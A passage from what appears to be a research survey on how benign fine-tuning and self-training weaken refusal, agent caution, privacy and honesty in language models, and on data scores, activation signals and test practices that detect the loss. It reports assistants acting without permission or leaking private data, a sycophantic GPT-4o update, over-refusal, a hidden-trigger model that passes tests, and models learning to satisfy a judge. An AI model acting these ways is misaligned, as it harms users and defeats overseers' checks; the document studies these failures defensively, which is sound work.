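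Assistants that had rewritten themselves completed 340 of the 720 later tasks, compared with 257 for unchanged ones. The rewritten assistants behaved unsafely in 316 of the tasks and the unchanged ones in none. The researchers had searched for tasks on which the unchanged assistant stayed safe and the rewritten one failed, so these safety counts overstate the difference. Across every version of the tasks tried during the search, the rewritten assistants failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts and the unchanged ones in 833. That comparison is fairer but probably still overstates the difference, since the search kept revising tasks to bring out such failures.

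A test of an agent should check for the kinds of failure already seen. One assistant wrote a tool that left sensitive details visible unless someone asked it to remove them. Others began to skip confirmation or assume they had authority to act. These shortcuts can help an assistant finish its work, so they may raise its completion score.

### Private information in its proper context

A capability check with added refusal tests still misses some losses. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied contextual privacy, the ability to judge whether sharing information is appropriate in a given situation. For example, an assistant might properly send a user's diagnosis to a doctor but not to an employer.

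They define a loss that standard tests would miss. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities that the original model and the fine-tuned model inappropriately reveal sensitive information, averaged over many contexts that contain it. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the two models' overall scores on standard tests. Privacy collapse occurs when both of these conditions hold:

$$
q_1 - q_0 > \tau
$$

$$
|s_1 - s_0| \le \epsilon
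$$

The first condition means that the fine-tuned model's rate of leaking information exceeds the original's by more than a threshold $\tau$. The second means that its performance on standard tests, which include safety tests as well as skill tests, has changed by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each of three datasets to see whether ordinary data could cause such a loss. They measured privacy with PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which a model sees a user's details and a record of tool use and must choose the appropriate option.

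| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% lower | 20.4% lower |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% lower | 18.9% lower |

These falls are relative to each model's starting accuracy, so a model that began with 90 per cent of the scenarios right and fell by 20 per cent would end at 72 per cent. The third dataset, GSM8K, caused no measurable loss.

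After the first two kinds of training, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2 per cent. Scores on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, held steady or improved. A developer who ran only these two tests would have accepted all these candidates.

A controlled experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that the loss came from training the assistant to decide for itself what user data to look up and use. They wrote two answers to each of 3,000 office tasks, both of which solved the task equally well. In the first, the assistant asked for permission before looking through the user's emails or files. In the second, it made that decision itself. Training on the first kind lowered privacy scores by less than 1.5 per cent, while training on the second lowered PrivacyLens accuracy by an average of 70.2 per cent across models.

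The second set contained no privacy violations, but it taught the model to use personal information without asking, which is close to what PrivacyLens penalises. The falls of 17 to 24 per cent are therefore a better guide to accidental damage. The second set's results still matter for self-training, because a loop that rewards an assistant for finishing tasks without interrupting the user could teach the same habit. Goel and colleagues also found losses after training on debugging code that prints internal variables, so data without conversations can weaken privacy too.

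A model may lose either refusal or privacy behaviour while keeping the other. Fine-tuning on GSM8K left privacy almost unchanged in the two OpenAI models, but Heimann and Jacob found that it weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-3B. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give developers good reason to test both behaviours.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also release an unsafe update after extensive testing if none of the tests covers the behaviour that has changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI said this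 behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations did not catch the problem before the update's release. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, users responded well to the new model. Some testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The positive results from users persuaded the company to release the update.

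OpenAI's standard evaluations did not look specifically for sycophancy, according to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of the company's explanation. The testers' doubts were the only warning, and OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the good results. User approval was a poor substitute because people may enjoy being told they are right, so becoming less honest could raise a model's score with users.

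OpenAI updates the model through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This product update made several training changes, including new reward signals based on user feedback, which may have overpowered existing safeguards. The episode shows that an update can pass its tests and still make an important behaviour worse. It wasn't a benign fine-tuning experiment, so it doesn't show that training on mathematics makes a model flatter its users.

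The episode is unusually well documented. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised broader evaluations and more ways for users to test a model before deployment. Willison (2025) criticised that statement as thin, but compared the longer account that followed to a good postmortem after a service outage. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so three days was long enough for the update to reach a very large number of them.

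### Long conversations and other languages

Most evidence about refusal after benign fine-tuning comes from single requests in English. Qi and colleagues tested refusal with 330 single-message requests, and each of their fine-tuning examples had only one exchange, so their results do not show whether a candidate that refuses a harmful request in the first message would still refuse it after a long, friendly conversation.

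When researchers supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, Llama-2 often continued it. A long conversation could have a similar effect if the model's earlier answers had already partly helped with something harmful. This is an inference from an experiment on the openings of answers, not a measured effect of benign fine-tuning, so a developer should test it directly.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly for English and leave other languages to future work. The closest evidence of a loss in other languages comes from Zhang and colleagues' ten-language experiment, but its training prompts were harmful, so it doesn't show what effect ordinary data would have.

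Alam and colleagues found that the language of the training data affected safety in the image generators they studied. With a safety method called ESD, robustness was 0.684 after training on general English captions, but 0.227 with Arabic and 0.261 with Hindi. With another method, MACE, it was higher with Arabic (0.979) than with English (0.657). A developer who trains on a new language can't assume that an earlier safety result in English still applies, and a skill test in either language wouldn't show whether it does.

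### Over-refusal

A model that refuses too much can still score well on a check that counts only harmful answers. Benign fine-tuning tends to make models refuse less, as it did when Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics. Over-refusal becomes a greater concern when a developer adds refusals to the training data to protect safety.

Capability checks can also easily miss over-refusal, where a model refuses legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Mathematics problems don't resemble dangerous requests, so a model might solve every problem in GSM8K and still refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a medicine is dangerous.

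A lower skill score isn't reliable evidence of over-refusal either. After training on 10,000 extra refusals, Llama's ARC-Easy score fell from 82.2 to 72.5 per cent. If the test program scored the answers by the probabilities the model gave them, the model could not refuse, so the fall more likely reflects damaged knowledge. To measure over-refusal, a developer has to give the model harmless requests and read its replies.

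### The behaviours to protect

The table gives a test for each behaviour and the most relevant evidence on whether benign fine-tuning changes it.

| Behaviour | Why a skill score does not show its loss | A test that does | Evidence from benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing every category of harm | Skill questions contain no harmful requests | Harmful requests, counted by category | Losses in several language models, uneven across categories |
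| Acting cautiously as an agent | The score counts completed tasks, including those completed unsafely | Simulated tasks with phishing sites, harmful instructions and actions that need permission | Loss in SEAgent after self-training |
| Keeping private information in context | Sharing too much can help complete a task | Scenarios where the same information suits one recipient but not another | Losses after training on emotional and customer support conversations |
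| Honesty against flattery | Questions with fixed answers put no social pressure on the model, and users may like flattery | Conversations where the user is wrong or plans something rash | None from the GPT-4o episode, which was a product update |
| Refusing in long conversations | Most skill questions are single messages | Harmful requests that develop over several messages | None from the single-message tests described above |
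| Refusing in other languages | English skill tests contain no requests in those languages | The same harmful requests in each language the model will serve | Indirect: text models trained on harmful prompts with safe answers, and image generators |
| Answering harmless requests | Ordinary skill questions do not look dangerous | Harmless requests with alarming wording | Over-refusal fell after training on mathematics |

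## Warnings from the training data and from inside the model

A developer can test the behaviours in the table only after training a candidate model. They can get some warnings earlier and with fewer resources by examining the data before training and the model's activations and weights during training.

### Why content filters pass benign data

A content filter is a classifier that labels text as harmful or harmless. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* that filters such as OpenAI's Moderation API easily catch openly harmful training examples. They pass a school mathematics problem because nothing in it is harmful. But benign fine-tuning damages safety through the changes an example makes to a particular model's weights, and a filter checks only the text.

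In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard over several datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each. A judge then scored each model's answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (worst). Llama Guard flagged 5.0 per cent of one dataset, yet the model trained on it averaged 1.00. It flagged none of another dataset, which the researchers had built to weaken refusal without using harmful content, but the model trained on that dataset averaged 2.82.

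A developer can give the training prompts to the incumbent model and count its refusals. If the incumbent refuses a harmless prompt that the training data answer, training on that example works directly against refusal. This check takes only one answer per prompt, but it predicts the outcome poorly. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of nine versions of a benign dataset. Depending on the version, the model refused 33 to 100 per cent of the training prompts beforehand, and its harmful compliance rate afterwards was 5 to 69 per cent. The two rates were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.10). Each version had only one training run, but some differences are too large to ignore. Two versions with initial refusal rates of 91 and 94 per cent ended with harmful compliance rates of 69 and 5 per cent, respectively.

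The researchers think the difference depends on whether the model can fit the new answers with a narrow rule that doesn't change its other refusals. They have no way to measure this in advance for an arbitrary dataset.

### Scoring each training example

Other methods estimate what training on a single example would do to the model. Many of them use gradients. Let $z$ be a training example, $z'$ a test example and $\ell$ the loss. After one small step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, the loss on $z'$ falls by approximately

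$$
\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)
$$

If $z'$ pairs a harmful request with a harmful answer, a positive result means that training on $z$ makes the harmful answer more probable.

The method of He, Xia and Henderson needs two reference sets, one of harmful examples and one of safe examples. A benign example is more suspect the more it resembles the harmful set and the less it resembles the safe one. The comparison can use gradients or representations, which are the activations the model computes for each example. Representations take less computing because they need only a forward pass over the data, while calculating a gradient for every example takes about as much computing as one epoch of training. Guan and colleagues object that the results depend on which reference examples the developer chooses.

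Their own score needs no reference sets. They put $z$ in place of $z'$, which turns the product of gradients into the squared length of the example's own gradient. A large value marks an outlier, an example that would move the weights unusually far. More than 90 per cent of the examples ranked highest this way had very short answers, so Guan and colleagues added a term for the length of the answer $a$:

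$$
\text{score}(z)=\log\left(\lVert\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2+1\right)+\log\left(\text{len}(a)+1\right)
$$

They tested the score by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked Dolly examples. GPT-4 gave the resulting answers an average harm score of 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random examples. Training on the 100 examples chosen by the reference-set method gave 3.40. On this model, both methods identified examples that weakened safety much more than random ones did.

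In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues (a different team) compare each example's effect with two directions in the weights. The danger direction, which the team also used to follow drift during training, comes from a copy of the model trained on 3,000 harmful examples. A second copy, trained with DPO on about 10,000 safety preference pairs, supplies a safety direction. Let $\Delta W_m(z)$ be the change that one training step on $z$ would make to weight matrix $m$, and let $\hat V_m$ be the part of a direction that belongs to that matrix, scaled to length 1. The risk score is

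$$
\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m\left\langle\frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert\Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle
$$

A high score means that the step would move the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safer one. This method needs the most computation because it requires a gradient for every example, two extra training runs, and a search for a starting checkpoint where small weight changes strongly affect safety. With a less sensitive checkpoint, the scores separated dangerous from safe examples only about half as well.

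Wang and colleagues compared the methods by ranking the data with each method and taking five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk. They trained a separate model on each group for ten epochs, with settings chosen to produce a large loss of safety. The table gives the harmful compliance rates after training on the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups from Dolly. The figures for the weight-movement score use the better of two danger directions.

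| Scoring method | Qwen3-8B, highest → lowest risk | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highest → lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference sets, compared by representation | 9.6% → 25.6% | 46.4% → 23.1% |
| Reference sets, compared by gradient | 3.5% → 15.6% | 56.6% → 16.9% |
| Outlier score with length term | 48.4% → 20.9% | 22.9% → 27.6% |
| LARF (representations at safety-sensitive layers) | 84.2% → 1.1% | 61.3% → 11.1% |
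| Reward model that rates the text for safety | 59.8% → 5.5% | 67.6% → 20.2% |
| Weight movement | 71.3% → 2.6% | 79.8% → 4.7% |

A useful score should give a much higher rate on the left of each arrow. Both reference-set methods reversed the order for Qwen, as did the outlier score for Llama. LARF separated the groups most widely for Qwen but not at all for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the rates were 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. The weight-movement score put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 settings. However, Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the reference-set and outlier methods were built to find a few extreme examples rather than to rank a whole dataset.

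The reward model did surprisingly well for a method that calculates no gradients. Across three models and two datasets, the average gap between its highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the weight-movement score. A graded safety rating can evidently pick up differences that a yes-or-no filter misses. The reward model often put the middle groups in the wrong order, but a developer with little computing power could start with it.

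Scoring training data with a small model saves compute. Rankings from Qwen3-8B worked for the larger Qwen3-32B, which fulfilled 28.9 per cent of harmful requests after training on the group ranked riskiest and 2.0 per cent after training on the group ranked safest. The same rankings worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, which still fulfilled 28.0 per cent after training on the group ranked safest.

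### Screening prompts for self-distillation

These scores apply to prompts with known answers, but in a self-training loop the model has yet to write the answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore suggest using their search for damaging benign prompts in reverse, as a filter. It needs $n$ harmful prompts $x_i$, each with a compliant answer $y_i^+$ from a model that has already become unsafe and a safe answer $y_i^-$ from the original. The filter measures the model's preference for compliance as

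$$
J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\log p_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{|y_i^+|}-\frac{\log p_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{|y_i^-|}\right]
$$

Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. For each benign prompt $x$, the developer has the model write an answer and calculates the weight change $\Delta\theta(x)$ that one self-distillation update would make. The score, $\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta(x)$, estimates how much the update would raise $J$.

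In the runs on the 20 lowest-scoring prompts, this filter protected Qwen3-14B but not Phi-4. The scores came from the original weights and may have gone out of date over the 200 training updates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the filter a coarse guard.

A developer can use any of these scores to decide which examples to read or leave out. But removing the suspect examples doesn't make the remaining data safe. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 on the Alpaca examples least like harmful data, the model's safety still weakened badly. The overall change in the weights can weaken refusal even when no single example stands out.

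### Activations on harmful prompts

During training, a developer can run each saved checkpoint on the same few hundred harmful prompts and compare its activations with those of the reference checkpoint. These prompts must never enter the training data. The model only has to process the prompts, not generate answers, so no judge is needed to label them.

Refusal depends on a small number of directions in the activations, and *RefusalGuard* tracks several of them together. Let the columns of $B_0$ be $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 taken from the original model, and let $h$ be an activation on a harmful prompt. The paper's first two measures then reduce to

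$$
\text{magnitude}=\lVert B_0^\top h\rVert,\qquad \text{alignment}=\frac{\lVert B_0^\top h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}
$$

If the magnitude falls, harmful prompts activate the original refusal directions less strongly. Alignment divides by the length of the whole activation, so it does not fall just because all the activations shrink.

The refusal directions can also move. To measure this, the developer extracts them again from the checkpoint, as $B_t$, and calculates

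$$
\text{drift}=1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*
$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ stands for the sum of the matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. If there were only one direction, a drift of 0.31 would mean it had turned about 46 degrees.

A fourth measure, interference, is the share of a training update's effect on $h$ that falls along the original refusal directions. The published formula uses the gradient of the training loss on a harmful prompt, but benign data include no target answer for such a prompt. A developer could instead use the change in $h$ between two checkpoints.

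*RefusalGuard* reports these values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with magnitude scaled so that it starts at 1:

| Training step | Alignment | Magnitude | Drift | Interference | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 31% |
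| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |

These values come from training on 10 harmful examples, so they can't serve as thresholds for benign fine-tuning. In the same paper, Llama fulfilled 35 to 37 per cent of AdvBench requests after LoRA training on mathematics, medical questions and general instructions. The paper reports no internal measurements for those runs.

Even in the harmful run, the internal measures changed alongside behaviour, not ahead of it. By step 100, harmful compliance had already risen by 4 points. The advantage of the measures is that a developer can take them often. The choice of layer also matters. Among the five layers measured, drift was greatest at layer 16, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24.

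### Token margins and distance from the reference

Refusal may fail only in the last layers, so a developer should also monitor the model's output. One way is to track the margin that Guo and colleagues used, which is the top refusal token's score minus the top compliance token's at the start of the answer. If this margin falls from 5 to 1 on some prompt, the refusal token goes from about 148 times as probable as the compliance token to only 2.7 times. A test that always picks the most probable token would show no change, because the model would still refuse. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, and these two are the only options, it would start its answer with the compliance token about 27 per cent of the time.

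The probability of a whole refusal sentence depends less on a single token. *Safety Offset Learning* measured the average loss per token on the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." for four sets of benign prompts. As the loss fell from 1.19 to 0.89, 0.58 and 0.26, the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused rose from 6 to 18, 49 and 88 per cent. A developer would need to check this link on harmful prompts, and a model that has only changed the wording of its refusals would look less safe than it is. The preference $J$ similarly compares complete answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it to score data, but a developer could also calculate it at every checkpoint.

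To catch changes that a list of refusal phrases would miss, a developer can measure the distance from the reference checkpoint. The reference model answers $N$ harmful prompts once, and the developer stores the answers $y_i$. At token position $t$, the average distance of a later checkpoint is

$$
D_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\big)
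$$

The first few positions need a separate average, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that most of the change in self-distillation occurred there. KL divergence rises whether a model becomes more or less willing to refuse, so the developer needs the margin to tell which has happened.

Another measure is how far the weights have moved along the danger direction. This distance rose throughout training for all three models that Wang and colleagues trained on Dolly and Alpaca. For Qwen3-8B, it ended at about 8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, with a final safety score of 3.8, and at about 12 after training on 50,000, with a final score of −0.3. But safety fell suddenly in some runs and steadily in others, so a threshold set on one model may not work for another.

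### What a developer can do with a warning

If a signal crosses a limit set before the run, the developer can save the checkpoint and either stop training or continue it while running the full refusal tests on that checkpoint. The warning can also help the developer choose tests. For instance, if the margin has shrunk mainly on fraud prompts, the developer can add more fraud requests to the tests.

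A candidate can become unsafe while these signals stay steady, so steady signals are not a reason to accept it. In the Dolly run, Qwen3-8B's weights barely moved along the safety direction while the model was becoming unsafe. *RefusalGuard* also trained Llama with a penalty that protected the refusal directions. The magnitude stayed at 0.90 and drift reached only 0.11, but harmful compliance still rose from 7 to 12 per cent, which is more than a tolerance of 2 points would allow. None of these signals measures flattery or the handling of private information.

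The experiments compare groups of examples or follow individual runs, so they don't measure a false-alarm rate (the share of safe candidates that trigger a warning) or a miss rate (the share of unsafe candidates that don't). A developer can estimate both by recording the signals and the full test results for every candidate. For example, if 10 of 40 past candidates failed the full tests, and a signal gave a warning for 8 of those 10 and for 6 of the 30 that passed, both estimates would be 20 per cent. But with only 10 failures, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent, so a candidate that triggers no warning still has to go through the full tests.

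## Testing the candidate and scoring its answers

A developer tests the candidate and the reference checkpoint on the same harmful requests, under the same conditions. Mistakes in choosing the requests, running the models or scoring the answers can hide a loss of safety or make one appear where there is none.

### Choosing the prompts

Studies of fine-tuned models often use one or more of these five published test sets:

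| Test set | Contents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories | Finding a loss in one broad category |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful requests, 10 in each of 44 categories | Finding narrow gaps in refusal |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | Measuring how much a harmful answer would help, as well as whether the model refused |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful text requests and a classifier for the answers | Comparing results with those of other studies |
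| XSTest | 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with similar wording | Telling lost refusals from reduced over-refusal |

SORRY-Bench covers hate speech and help with crimes, but also political persuasion and unqualified medical or legal advice. Some developers let their models answer these latter requests, so they need to decide before the test which categories count. Each category has only 10 requests, so one answer changes its compliance rate by 10 percentage points. A rise in one category is therefore a reason to test it further, but is too imprecise to measure how much safety behaviour was lost.

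The choice of test set can determine whether a candidate looks safer or less safe than the original model. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with LoRA. By the end of training, its rate of harmful answers was well below the original's on SORRY-Bench but above it on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The same judge scored both sets of answers. A developer who used only SORRY-Bench would have reported an improvement.

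Averaging results across several test sets can also hide a loss. SafeTune, a software library described in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), averages the refusal rates on seven test sets. A 14-point fall on one set lowers that average by only 2 points, so a developer should also check each set's result.

The harmless prompts need a separate score. OR-Bench, one of SafeTune's test sets, contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. SafeTune includes only the harmful ones in its average and reports refusals of the harmless ones as errors. If the average included both, a model could raise its safety score by refusing harmless requests.

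All five sets in the table consist mainly of single English messages, so a developer who wants to protect other behaviours, such as privacy and caution in agents, has to add tests for them.

### Prompts the training loop never sees

A model trained on the test prompts can learn to refuse them even if it no longer refuses other harmful prompts. This can happen by accident in a self-training loop, for example if a developer adds published harmful prompts to the training data to repair an earlier loss of refusals. Before each round, the developer should search the training data for copies and close paraphrases of the test prompts. The developer should also keep some test prompts private, because published ones may already have been in the pretraining data.

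Splitting a test set between training and testing gives only a partial check. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used about 60 per cent of each of 15 test sets to build a patch that strengthens refusal, then tested it on the rest. They note that their results don't show how well the patch works on prompts from elsewhere, because both parts came from the same sets. To test that, a developer has to keep at least one whole set out of training.

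Prompts can also give misleading results if a developer uses them repeatedly to choose between candidates. Suppose ten candidates are equally safe, and chance gives each one's measured harmful compliance rate a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the candidate with the lowest measured rate will look about 1.5 points safer than it is. A developer can guard against this by keeping a separate set of prompts for occasional comparisons with the reference checkpoint and never using it to choose between candidates.

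### The same conditions for both models

Before a chat model receives a user's message, a program puts the message into a template, which marks who is speaking and may add a system prompt. The template in the fine-tuning data often differs from the one in the finished product.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difference affects measured safety. The study fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on benign data, including GSM8K, and varied the templates used in training and testing. Leaving a safety prompt out of the training template but including it in the test greatly reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour. This may be because fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour most under the template it was trained with.

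A developer should therefore test the reference checkpoint and the candidate with both the training template and the service template. Tests with the service template show how the product will behave, while tests with the training template may reveal a loss that doesn't appear under the service template. That loss matters if users can change the system prompt, as they can with open weights and many APIs. After Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B, for example, the model complied with harmful requests far more often without its default system prompt than with it.

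Even carefully chosen templates can't cover every case. In 2023, Qi and colleagues built a model that passed safety tests on plain prompts but failed them under a hidden condition.

The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, also has to match. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral-7B showed no clear difference.

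Higher temperatures can make refusals less reliable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 31 prompts that models started to comply with at temperature 0 before refusing. At temperature 2.0, 104 of 310 new answers to these prompts were coherent and did not refuse, and 31 were harmful. A developer should test at the product's normal temperature and at the highest one users can choose.

Testing a model through a provider's service measures the whole service, including the provider's safeguards, so it doesn't show how the weights alone would behave. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before, unlike both open models. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test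 questions, so they dropped ten of the questions.

### Why refusal phrases miscount

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for phrases such as "I cannot". Heimann and Jacob rejected this method because it misses refusals from fine-tuned models, and the number it misses depends on the model's style. For example, a model trained on short, direct answers might refuse with "That would be fraud." The search would find no refusal phrase and count the answer as compliance, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe.

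A phrase search can also count a helpful answer as a refusal. The phrase list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't", which could easily appear in a helpful answer. People therefore reviewed the answers after the program had searched them.

A program that judges an answer by its opening can also get it wrong. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a detector that recognises refusals by their first words, and the detector missed 715 of 8,512 refusals from seven models. The missed refusals included answers to the 31 prompts from the temperature test, because those answers began by complying.

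*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends using phrase matching to measure over-refusal. It cites earlier work that checked the method against human labels on XSTest, and adds that results from a fixed list of phrases are easier to reproduce than those from a commercial judge. It uses Llama Guard 3 to measure harm but not over-refusal, because that classifier detects harmful content and a needless refusal contains none.

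On fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did. On the base model it found more, 3.2 per cent compared with 0.4 per cent. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* explains that base models don't reliably use the stock phrases. This supports Heimann and Jacob's objection, since fine-tuning can also move a model away from those phrases. Phrase matching still works as a quick check, but a developer shouldn't use it to decide whether to accept a candidate.

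### Checking the judge against people

A judge model can recognise refusals in unfamiliar wording, but it needs a clear definition of refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it withholds the requested information, even if it looks helpful and offers general advice. Without such a rule, two judges could reasonably label the same vague answer differently.

The next step is to compare the judge's labels with human ones. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three of the researchers independently labelled answers to XSTest prompts. WildGuard, an open classifier, agreed with their consensus on 96.3 per cent of the answers, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0 per cent. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

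$$
\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}
$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. WildGuard scored 0.93 and phrase matching scored 0.80. WildGuard's disagreements with people were typically over answers that partly complied, and people also disagreed with each other about those answers.

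High overall agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $a$ the share of these that the judge flags, and $b$ the share of the remaining answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$
m=ah+b(1-h)
$$

Suppose the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 2 per cent of safe ones. It will flag 2.9 per cent of all answers from a reference checkpoint whose true rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent, and 10.8 per cent from a candidate whose true rate is 10 per cent. But if the candidate has lost no safety and its true rate is still 1 per cent, the judge will also flag 10.8 per cent of its answers if the candidate's new style makes the judge wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones.

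People therefore have to label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If harmful answers are rare, a random sample will contain too few to show how many the judge misses. The developer can have people label every answer the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. A judge may also refuse to label an answer, as *Think Before Refusal* warns, so the developer should count missing labels and have people fill them in.

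Heimann and Jacob chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Qwen models because it comes from another model family. A judge from the same family might share the candidate's blind spots. In a self-training loop, the judge must stay the same between rounds. If each version judged its successor, the scoring standard could change along with the model. The developer shouldn't use the same judge to reward answers during training, because the model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming safer.

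Using several judges reveals disagreements but doesn't resolve them. Han and Takahashi used one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma model to label 275,966 answers from tests of safety, over-refusal and general skill. All three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of the answers. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would all agree 25 per cent of the time, although these judges sometimes had more than two options.

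The judges disagreed enough that when Han and Takahashi scored the same answers with one judge instead of a majority vote, the patch's measured effect on safety sometimes switched between positive and negative. The majority could also be wrong, since it labelled some answers as harmful even though they began with a refusal. There were no human labels to check the majority against.

### Refusal and harmfulness

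SORRY-Bench includes a Mistral model, trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples, that classifies whether an answer complies with the request. In its original test, its agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.81. Llama Guard 3 classifies whether an answer is harmful. The two can give different results on the same answers because a model can comply with a request without giving harmful help.

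Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both judges on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. The compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two rates often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, harmfulness fell while compliance rose overall, so a developer could have reported either an improvement or a loss in safety, depending on which judge they used.

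Answers that a judge counts as compliant can differ greatly in toxicity. Fraser and colleagues asked fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models for insults to use against a relative, and the SORRY-Bench judge counted both answers as compliance, although Llama had written only an odd remark about the economy. Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that readers will find a text toxic, scored the Llama answer 0.040 and the Mistral answer 0.899.

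Before the test, a developer should choose the main measure based on what the model is supposed to do. The compliance rate matters more if the model must refuse certain requests, while the harmfulness rate matters more if it may answer a harmful request with safe, general information. Reporting both rates helps explain a surprising result.

### Answers that make no sense

Fine-tuning can make a model answer harmful requests with nonsense, which judges may label as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this while comparing safety with skill. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and on four datasets with checkable answers: GSM8K, Science10k (multiple-choice science questions with reasoning), BoolQ (answered with true or false) and ARC (school science questions answered with a single letter).

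They fine-tuned with LoRA for five epochs, using four combinations of rank and trained layers, and gave each checkpoint 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. For the checkable datasets, they reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, since a developer would probably choose that one. The table gives the percentage of each reported checkpoint's answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful.

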